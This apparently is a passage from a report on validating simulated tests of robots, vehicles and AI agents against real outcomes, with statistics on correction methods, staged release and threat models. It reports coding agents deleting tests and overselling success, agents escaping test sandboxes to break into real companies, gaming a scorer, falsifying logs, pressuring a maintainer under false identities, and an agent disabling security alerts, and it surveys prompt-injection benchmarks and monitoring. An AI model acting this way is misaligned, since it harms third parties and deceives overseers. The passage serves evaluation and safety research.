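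Simulated results can still agree well with real ones for recent policies. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between the two, based on 752 real tasks in which robots picked up objects. Its comparisons for opening and closing things used fewer real trials and were less certain. The developer of an office assistant would likewise need to check agreement separately for payments, mail and calendar tasks.

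### Learned video simulators

Physics simulators need a model of every object. A learned video simulator instead predicts the later frames from the first camera images and the robot's commands. ToolEmu is similar, but it uses a language model to generate tool outputs.

The largest test, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), compared generated videos with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on familiar tasks. It also predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause more trouble than new backgrounds or clutter. But its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos. Each video lasted only eight seconds, which limits how far errors can build up.

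The researchers also found dangerous behaviour in the simulator. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close it. The researchers staged both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. This confirms that the failures can happen, but it doesn't show how often, because the researchers had searched for hazardous scenes.

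Other video simulators overstate how well robots perform. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces part of the problem to videos that turn failed grasps into successes. Its line of best fit for earlier simulators implies that a policy with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. *DreamTrue* cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, though its "true" rates came from a physics simulator, not real robots.

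*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983 across six policies. Its simulator was given the actions the policy had taken, in order, in each of 90 matched sessions and had to predict the outcome. This is easier than predicting what the policy will do, because a policy that receives a slightly wrong image may choose a different action. For the office assistant, it would be like giving the simulator every tool call from a real run and having it predict only whether a leak followed.

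The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says a simulator should preserve policies' real ranking, success rates and "risk profile", but its central measure is the correlation between simulated and real success rates. A success rate counts dropping a block and hitting a person's hand equally as failures, so a simulator that matches real success rates may still be wrong about how dangerous a policy is.

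### Correcting a simulated rate with real trials

To estimate an actual failure rate, researchers can measure the simulator's error on a small set of real trials and subtract it from the simulated rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method, SureSim, uses *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that combines many predictions with a few reliable measurements.

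They draw situations at random from those the robot should handle. In $n$ of them they run both a real trial, with result $Y_i$, and a matching simulated trial, with result $f_i$. They run $N$ further situations in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Suppose a policy fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials it fails five times in reality and twice in simulation, a difference of +3 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 5%. Its approximate variance is

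$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

The 10,000 simulated trials alone would leave a margin of about 0.3 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs, and its size depends on whether the simulator fails in the same situations as the real robot. The table shows two cases, both with an estimate of 5%.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that fail in both settings | 1 | 2 |
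| Pairs that fail only in reality | 4 | 3 |
| Pairs that fail only in simulation | 1 | 0 |
| 95% margin around the 5% estimate | ±4.4 points | ±3.4 points |
| Real trials that would give the same margin | 96 | 162 |

Simulator B saves 62 real trials. Raising the number of simulated trials from 10,000 to a million would save only one more. Simulator A saves none, and its user would do slightly better to ignore the simulation and report five real failures in 100. (These margins use a normal approximation, which is rough for so few failures. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that remain valid for small samples.)

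With enough simulated trials, the simulator helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real results do:

$$\text{Var}(Y-f)<\text{Var}(Y)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\rho>\frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results across situations for one policy, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations of the simulated and real results. When the standard deviations are equal, $\rho$ must exceed 0.5. This differs from the correlation across policies in the earlier studies, because a simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be useless for predicting which tasks one of them will fail.

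Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that moved toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for partly completed tasks. Each row of the table uses 60 paired results.

| Policy and test | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real results | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, tested on many | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
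| General policy, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General policy, without the hardest position | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last row, the robot almost always succeeded, and the simulator couldn't predict the few failures. Much the same would be true of a reasonably safe office assistant. If 300 paired tasks showed no difference between the simulator and the office, outcomes could still differ in up to 1% of tasks by the rule of three, or 500 a day. The method can correct a large error in the estimated rate of a common failure, but it can't establish that a failure is rare without many real trials.

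The paired situations must also represent those in the larger simulation. In the experiment with four starting positions, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on copies of the real objects and 0.772 on about 2,100 objects from a digital library. The formula then gives 0.777, which is 0.048 below the 0.825 measured on the real objects. The library objects seem to have been harder, and the paired trials can't correct for that. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists.

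### Credibility assessment in driving rules

Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing safety through road driving alone could take hundreds of millions of miles, so car makers need simulation and regulators have to decide when to trust it. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of a UN Regulation on vehicle approval, numbered 185 in GlobalAutoRegs' record of the final amendments, and a separate global technical regulation.

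Under these rules, manufacturers must show that their test environments, including simulators, meet credibility criteria. A *credibility assessment* evaluates whether a simulator is good enough for a particular use. The European Union had already included one in its 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. That regulation lists five properties to assess: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and conditions under test.

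Engineers might compare simulated and measured stopping distances on a dry track at up to 60 km/h. Close agreement would support using the simulator for dry roads at those speeds. Icy roads would be outside the simulator's *validity domain*, the range of conditions in which there is evidence that it is accurate. Even if the simulator is credible for braking, it could be useless for predicting whether a pedestrian will step into the road.

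Even a credible simulator provides only part of the safety evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, describes simulation, track tests and real-world tests, along with periodic internal and external audits. Track tests let engineers repeat a dangerous manoeuvre with the actual car and compare the result with the simulation. Road tests expose the car to unscripted traffic, and audits examine how the company finds and manages risks. After approval, manufacturers must monitor vehicles in service and report on their safety, which can reveal failures too rare to appear in earlier tests.

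Manufacturers must present this evidence in a safety case. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley notes that the draft relies on assurance of the whole process instead of explicit performance metrics, so passing a set number of simulated miles would not be enough. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

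The credibility of a simulated crash rate needs a separate check because the rate depends on how the simulated drivers behave. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) argues that replaying recorded traffic is too limited because the recorded drivers can't react to the automated car. For the crash rate to be accurate, simulated drivers must react to the car and show each behavior as often as real drivers do.

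One way to get the right crash frequency is to adjust how often simulated drivers make mistakes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) assigns a probability to each human error, then changes those probabilities until each type of crash happens about as often as in real statistics. The method assumes that doubling an error's frequency doubles the crashes it causes. Close agreement afterwards shows that the adjustment worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the simulator will predict crashes involving an automated car, whose mistakes and reactions may differ from a person's.

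*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares its generated crashes with real crash records and finds a similar mix of crash types. A simulator could reproduce that mix exactly and still produce ten times as many crashes per mile as occur in real driving.

*TeraSim* (2025) estimates a crash rate for Autoware's planning software. In about 6,000 simulated episodes, vehicles using the software crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. However, the human rate comes from real roads, and the study gives no comparable road figure for Autoware. The result could reflect poor driving, an inaccurate simulator or both. Separating these explanations would require testing the same system in simulation and on real roads. Roboticists routinely make this kind of comparison, but crashes are rare enough that the road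 test would need a very large fleet.

### What carries over to software agents

The office assistant's developer can also run paired trials, using an exact copy of a mailbox in a sandbox, which is easier to make than an exact copy of a kitchen. The developer could give the assistant the same request in the copy and in the real office, where an employee would approve every outgoing message and payment, and compare what the assistant tried to do. The developer should check agreement separately for each kind of harm, on versions of the assistant that weren't used to tune the simulator. OpenAI's researchers did part of this when they compared forecast rates with real ones, but they couldn't run each conversation both in simulation and in real use.

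Stating a simulator's validity domain is just as useful for software. The developer might write that the simulator predicts misdirected mail when employees make requests in English, the agent uses the current mail tool, and the sender is cooperative. Requests in Korean, a new payment tool and forged invoices would then need separate evidence.

But an office changes faster than the physics that a robotics simulator models. Friction on a given table will be much the same next year, while a bank can change its payment page overnight and employees can change how they use the assistant within weeks. A paired comparison from March may no longer hold in June, so the developer has to repeat it whenever the tools, the model or the pattern of use changes.

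The correction in SureSim averages over situations drawn at random. This is reasonable for a kitchen robot, since nobody deliberately gives it the objects it handles worst, but an attacker can search for inputs that make an AI assistant fail. A thief who finds one email that makes the assistant forward payroll files can send it to every customer of the same product. Random paired trials from ordinary work would probably not include such an email, so the developer still needs a separate attack test.

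The assistant may also notice the test and behave differently. Paired trials can measure this effect only if the assistant takes the real-office trials for ordinary work. If an approval step on every message makes it as suspicious there as in the simulation, the paired results will agree and the correction will be close to zero, even though the assistant leaks more often once the approvals stop.

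## What live use and incidents add

Once employees use the office assistant for ordinary work, its logs record what people ask for, what the assistant does with its real permissions, and what happens to the people it writes to or pays. A simulator's designers could only guess at these. For example, while monitoring agents used inside the company, OpenAI found one that had disabled security alerts. A user had told the agent not to send Slack messages, and it took this to cover monitoring notifications too. A tester could easily write that scenario now, but probably wouldn't have thought of it beforehand.

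### What production monitoring misses

*Production monitoring* means searching the records of deployed agents for failures. A monitor is a grader applied to real work, and it can miss failures just as a test grader can.

Safeguards also hide failures. OpenAI points out that when a safeguard blocks an action, the developer learns less about how the model would act without the safeguard. Suppose a company's mail server stops 95% of the messages in which its AI assistant tries to send private data outside the company. If five such messages get through in a month, the assistant has tried about 100 times. A developer who counts only those five would underestimate by a factor of 20 how many would get out without the filter. Logging the blocked attempts corrects the count, but doesn't show what the assistant would have done next.

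Live use also makes models harder to compare, because people give them different work. Suppose a new version of the assistant fails 1% of easy tasks and 4% of hard ones, while the old version fails 2% and 5%. If 80% of the new version's tasks are hard and 80% of the old version's are easy, the new version fails 3.4% of its tasks overall and the old one 2.6%, even though the new version does better on both kinds of task.

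The most serious drawback of live use is that harm has to occur before the developer can measure how often it happens. Measuring a rare leak rate to within 20% takes about 96 leaks in live use or in simulation, but each real leak exposes somebody's information. At one leak in 100,000 tasks, the developer would also have to wait more than six months for 96 leaks.

### Severe misbehaviour in real coding sessions

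Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Zhang looked for two behaviours. *Overselling success* means making false or overconfident statements about the work. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. *Monitor evasion* means weakening checks or review without the user's permission, for example by merging code into the main version of a project.

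A language model read each transcript and used a rubric to judge whether the behaviour was present and, if so, whether it was severe. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
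| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour therefore describes SWE-chat alone. Pooling the two sources would give about 1.1% for each behaviour, but that average depends on how many sessions came from each source.

The near-zero rates in Transluce's sessions suggest that the judge produces few false positives for severe cases, at least on transcripts like those. Zhang designed the rubric to limit false positives, which may have made the judge miss some real cases. The gap between the sources also shows how much a live failure rate can depend on who is using the agents and for what. Differences in users, projects, models and instructions could all have contributed, and people at an organisation that studies agent misbehaviour may supervise their agents unusually closely. Zhang warns against comparing models on this data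 because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

Other published rates are hard to compare with these. Williams and colleagues' graders found that GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in about 0.2% of ChatGPT replies. This is a rate per reply, unlike the 2%. If each reply independently carried a 0.2% risk, about 10% of sessions with 50 replies would contain at least one such failure. The two studies also counted different behaviours, and Zhang's figures cover only severe cases. The office assistant's developer can't assume that either rate applies to the assistant, but both are good reasons to check whether it ever reports a payment that it didn't make.

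### When tests reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents under test had acted against real people or companies. All three were running cybersecurity tests, in which they had asked agents to break into something and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. In each incident the testers had assumed something false, so the incidents are strong evidence about the tests. They provide little evidence of how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary office work.

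OpenAI relied on a sandbox to keep its agents off the internet and, in most tests, isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a test called ExploitGym found previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied software to the sandbox. They used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

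OpenAI gave outside investigators access to transcripts and messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, for much of the analysis, and they warn that it made errors.

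OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but not against unknown flaws. It had no test of how readily its agents would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and built one only afterwards. Live observation did produce warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among the signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The Decoder notes that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

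OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of models' reasoning during these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. However, its researchers improved their monitoring using what they learned from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different one. Logs can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. These cases were small trials, but a monitor that relied on a falsified record could be wrong about what an agent had done.

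The testers had also given agents tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The impossible tasks helped push agents to look for answers outside the test, whereas in an ordinary benchmark they would only lower the score. An office assistant could face similar pressure if a manager told it to pay a bill from an account it couldn't open.

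The agents also lacked the system prompts and other controls in OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the production scaffold and prompt reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. The system that attacked Hugging Face was therefore very different from the one customers use, even where the underlying model was the same.

Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompt described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment. Neither company had checked every route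 to the internet before the tests began.

Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
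- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The target list failed as well as the isolation, because the testers had invented a company without checking whether a real one had the same name, and the prompt set no limits on where to search. For much of the time, the agents also mistook the real world for a test, and they did harm as a result. Researchers usually worry about a different problem, that a model will recognise a test and behave better in it. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. A simulator would have included such a company only if a designer had thought of it.

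Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic sees this as a possible trend but cautions that the comparison was not controlled. The models faced different situations, and one run is not enough to establish that the newest model would usually stop.

In AISI's runs, the agents never broke out of their sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that they had deliberately been given internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had not expected them to use that access against real people. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press one of its maintainers to approve it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

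AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It hadn't told the agents to stay off real targets, because this had not clearly been necessary before. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the necessary instructions. AISI is not yet sure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

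### Why these incidents don't give a general failure rate

An incident can disprove an assumption such as "agents in this sandbox cannot reach the internet". Estimating a failure rate from incidents requires knowing the number of comparable runs, including those without incidents.

| Tester | Runs or agents involved | Total | Problem with dividing one by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 700 agents | Tens of thousands | Agents recruited one another |
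| Anthropic | 6 runs | 141,006 | The number with an open connection is unknown |
| AISI | 10 runs | 122 | Some agents reused accounts that others had left behind |

For Anthropic, the division gives about one run in 23,500. But if only 1,000 of the runs had an open connection and a reason to use it, the rate among those would be 0.6%, about 140 times as high. For OpenAI, even an exact total would not solve the problem, because the 700 agents shared one message board and took part in one attack. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, which shows that their outcomes depended strongly on one another.

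AISI's count comes closest to a usable rate. Of the 122 runs, 10 involved unsanctioned action. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35%, but the reused accounts make the real uncertainty larger. Even a precise figure would apply only to a hard hacking task with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off.

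The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but the company found it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A company that reports no incidents may have safe agents or may not have checked.

### Staged release

The incidents leave testers with a dilemma about how closed a test environment should be. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, argues that an environment that is too closed can hide what an agent can do, while an open one puts people who never agreed to take part at risk. It recommends moving from simulated networks to monitored environments with authorised targets and decoy data. Under its proposal, agents would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted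 destinations and human approval for any action that changes something.

*Staged release* applies the same idea to deployment. The developer first gives the agent to a few users with limited permissions, and extends its use only if its record is good enough. OpenAI took a similar approach to training after the July incident, keeping its largest planned run on hold while it checked the models' behaviour and its safeguards in smaller runs.

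For the office assistant, the first stage might involve 50 employees and 1,000 tasks a day, with a person approving every outgoing message and payment. If the assistant tried to leak something in 0.2% of tasks, it would make about 20 attempts over ten working days. Reviewers who caught 80% of them would let about four through, and the developer would almost certainly discover the problem by the second day. A full launch without approvals would produce 100 leaks every day.

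If the reviewers saw no attempted leaks, the upper limit on the rate of attempts would be 3/(0.8 × 10,000), or about 0.04%. That still allows about 19 attempts a day at full scale, but it is based on real requests and real files. The limit assumes that the tasks are independent, and similar requests from 50 people would supply less evidence than 10,000 independent tasks. The developer can measure how many leaks reviewers catch by planting a few faulty drafts. The test is worth repeating, because reviewers who have approved hundreds of good drafts may stop reading them.

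The rule of three can also set the size of each later stage. If the true failure rate were at the upper limit of $3/n$ after $n$ clean tasks, the average number of failures in a next stage of $m$ tasks would be

$$m\cdot\frac{3}{n}=\frac{3m}{n}$$

If an agent completes a large number of tasks without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below three divided by that number. At that upper limit, a next stage of similar tasks as large as all the earlier ones combined would produce three failures on average, and a stage ten times as large would produce 30. Permissions then limit the cost of each failure. With a bank limit of $500 per payment, three wrong payments could lose at most $1,500. Each stage as large as all the earlier ones combined doubles the total, so five such stages would bring 10,000 clean tasks to 320,000. If there were still no failures, that would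 be enough to show, with the same confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 100,000.

Tasks count towards the total only if the assistant did them under the same conditions, so when the developer removes the approvals or raises the payment limit, the count for the affected actions has to start again. Each stage must also last long enough for people to discover failures, since a supplier may not notice a missing payment for a month.

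A staged release also allows a fairer comparison between two versions of the assistant. The developer can assign each task to one version at random, so that neither gets more of the hard tasks.

An early stage of live use can reveal common failures, the real mix of requests and how well the simulated colleagues matched real ones. It will reveal much less about fraud, because a thief has little reason to study an assistant that 50 people use and that can't pay anyone without approval. That changes once the assistant handles 50,000 tasks a day and pays bills on its own.

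## Stating the scope of simulated evidence in a threat model

The office assistant can do harm by making a mistake, by obeying an employee who means harm, by following an instruction that an outsider planted in its mail, or because its model has aims that the developer never intended. The developer's 1,000 clean runs are mostly evidence about mistakes. A *threat model* states which harms, actors, routes and conditions an analysis considers and which it leaves out, so that readers don't mistake a result about one danger for a result about all of them. Test designers often omit this. Only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed explicitly specified the risks they covered.

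### What a threat model has to fix

A test result can bear on the deployed assistant only once the threat model has settled the following:

- The system, meaning the model version, the scaffold and its prompts, the tools, the permissions, and which safeguards were on. A result for the bare model may be a poor guide to the product, as OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face incident suggest.
- The people who might cause harm, and what each of them can reach. A supplier can only send mail, an employee can give instructions, and an administrator can rewrite the prompt.
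- The harms that count, and the point at which an attempt becomes a harm. The assistant might attach the payroll file to a message that a filter then blocks.
- The conditions of use, such as languages, types of task and human approval.
- The length of tasks, since every extra step is another chance to fail.
- The exclusions, with a reason for each.

Large developers have gaps here too. OpenAI is still extending its own fixed tests to more scaffolds, more realistic workloads and longer interactions.

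*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers start by drawing a *system boundary* around the parts of the world they are responsible for. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to answer for risks they can't control. The office assistant's boundary should include the mail filter and the payment limit, which the company can set, but not a supplier's mailbox, which a thief might take over. Engineers then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions, called the *operational design domain*, and they usually consider intended use, not attack. This approach works badly for the assistant, because its intended use includes reading mail from strangers, who may be attackers.

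The reason for an exclusion matters as much as the exclusion. If a threat model excludes attacks through the assistant's memory because only two administrators can edit it, an auditor can check that reason, and the restriction makes such an attack less likely. A lack of time may be an equally true reason, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

### Four sources of harm and the tests they need

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) sorts research on agent security by whether the user and the environment are benign or malicious. When both are benign, harm usually comes from the agent's own errors. A malicious user can misuse the agent, and a malicious environment can feed it hostile content. Some attacks are hard to classify, such as when an outsider persuades an honest user to paste in a harmful prompt. A misaligned policy, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, falls outside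 the scheme because the danger comes from the agent itself.

The same harm can have different sources. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that knows about a user's allergy but orders a product containing the allergen, because an attacker has altered the product's description. An agent that misread an accurate label would do the same damage. Testers can use a fair sample of ordinary orders to find out how often agents misread labels. They would learn very little from that sample about altered descriptions, because attackers decide how many of those there are and how convincing they look.

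For the agent's own errors, then, testers need a failure rate weighted by the mix of ordinary work, as before. An attacker doesn't choose situations in those proportions. If $A$ is the set of attacks that someone with a given access and budget could mount, and $f(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$, the figure that matters is the success rate of the best one:

$$f^*=\max_{a\in A} f(a)$$

Testers can only try some subset $T$ of those attacks, and the best attack in the subset can't beat the best attack overall:

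$$\max_{a\in T} f(a)\le f^*$$

A test can therefore set a lower limit on the assistant's vulnerability, but not an upper one. Testers should make the strongest attempt they can, because a weak attempt that fails leaves the lower limit near zero. More access makes $A$ larger, so $f^*$ can rise but not fall.

What counts as a strong attempt depends on the source of harm. Testing misuse requires someone to play an employee who rewords a refused request, invents a deadline, or splits a forbidden job into parts that look harmless, while testing hostile content requires someone to write the emails a thief would write.

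A misaligned policy needs two kinds of test. In one, testers search for situations that would lead the model to act against its instructions. OpenAI uses auditor agents for this, which change the task or environment, observe the response and plan the next attempt. In the other, testers assume the model is already hostile and check whether the controls hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models trying to escape their sandboxes, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they are not supposed to contact.

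### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Testers write a *fixed* set of attacks beforehand and use it unchanged. An *adaptive* attacker watches how the agent responds and adjusts the next attempt. Most safety benchmarks use fixed attacks. Yu and colleagues count 170 of the 210 as testing predefined risks with predetermined triggers, and 33 as searching for new versions of known risks.

Suppose the office assistant's developer plants instructions in 200 emails and two of them work, an attack success rate of 1%. Each email might have a 1% chance of working, in which case a thief who sends 300 of them has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Or two of the emails might always work and the other 198 never work, in which case a thief who finds one of the two can keep using it. The measured rate is 1% in both cases, but it doesn't describe the thief's chances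 in either, and it doesn't cover emails the developer didn't think of.

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of tests applies only to those tests. OpenAI's adaptive auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and inventing replacement records. Where these findings exposed gaps in its fixed tests, the company wrote new ones.

Fixed attack sets are still better for comparing two versions of an agent, because both versions face identical attacks. An adaptive test is harder to repeat, since a more skilful or luckier tester will get a higher attack success rate. When adaptive testers find nothing, the report should also describe how they searched. For example, "Two testers who knew the assistant's prompt sent 5,000 emails over ten days and never obtained a payroll record" includes the details readers need to weigh the result, which "The assistant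 resisted adaptive attacks" omits.

### How three benchmarks describe the attacker

AgentDojo, WASP and Risky-Bench all test planted instructions, but they give the attacker different powers. In AgentDojo, the attacker works through the data the agent's tools return. Evtimov and colleagues, who offer WASP as a more realistic alternative, mark AgentDojo as lacking a realistic threat model. They criticize earlier tests in general for often giving the attacker too much control. For example, someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent.

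WASP runs copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum in a sandbox, and its attacker is an ordinary user of those sites. The attacker can post an issue or a comment, but can't change the page layout, create pop-ups, edit other people's comments or see inside the agent. The attacker knows what the agent's user has asked for in one version, but not in a weaker version. The 21 attack goals include deleting the user's project and obtaining an access token.

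Evtimov and colleagues measured how often each agent began to follow the planted instruction and how often it achieved the attacker's goal. The first rate ranged from 16% to 86% across agents, and the second from 0% to 17%. The agent based on OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, had the highest rate on both measures. If it had finished every hijacking it started, it would have achieved the attacker's goal in 86% of cases instead of 17%. The agents' failure to finish attacks is "security by incompetence", which may disappear in a more capable model.

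Risky-Bench doesn't settle on one attacker. Zheng and colleagues define three levels of access:

1. *Interface-level*: the attacker can only write what the agent reads, as a user or through its surroundings.
2. *State-level*: the attacker can alter the agent's memory or the replies of its internal tools.
3. *Control-level*: the attacker can change the system's own instructions.

One study tested seven agents on 750 food-delivery, shop and travel tasks. Attacks succeeded in 25–60% of tasks on average, but the rate depended heavily on the attacker's access. In the shop tasks, Gemini 3 Flash failed 14% of the time when the hostile text was in its environment, such as in a product description. When attackers could change tool replies or system instructions, it failed more than 80% of the time.

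The average gives equal weight to five routes of attack, but no company faces all five equally. If attacks on an agent succeeded 15%, 40%, 50%, 80% and 80% of the time on the five routes, the average would be 53%. A company that has locked down its tools, memory and prompts might care only about the other two routes, where the rates are 15% and 40%. A company that gets tool software from a supplier it hardly knows can't dismiss the 80% rate for attacks through tools. Before using any of the three benchmarks, the office assistant's developer has to ask who could write to the assistant's inbox, memory and invoice database. A supplier's email is an ordinary part of the assistant's environment, but the assistant may trust a reply from the invoice database much more.

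### Claim, evidence and assumption in a safety case

A threat model lists the dangers a developer has to address, and a *safety case* has to show that the developer has addressed them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument for deployment in a given context. Whoever writes a safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, attaches evidence to each, and states the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. For the office assistant, one narrow claim might be that attempted leaks are rare. The evidence would be a count of them in a test, and one assumption is that the grader would have noticed them.

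Assumptions add up. If $d_i$ is the probability that assumption $i$ is false, then

$$P(\text{all assumptions hold})\ge 1-\sum_i d_i$$

If an argument rests on five assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. If one of them is as likely to be false as true, improving the other four cannot raise that chance above 50%. A developer should therefore say which assumption the argument depends on most and test that one next.

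Published safety cases, and plans for them, use simulated tests as one part of a larger argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's account for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says the argument has to cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the tests OpenAI has in mind for measuring alignment: offline evaluations, backtesting, worst-case stress tests, and checks on whether models recognise or game a test. If those results are too optimistic, the sandboxes and monitors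 still have to limit the damage.

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows how test evidence can depend on other evidence. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo will assess four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward such subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attack tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
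- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the claim about evaluations and attack tests rests mainly on constructed situations, and even a thorough search can't prove that there is no situation in which the agent would act unsafely. A clean record from internal use is reliable only to the extent that the monitors would have caught unsafe behavior.

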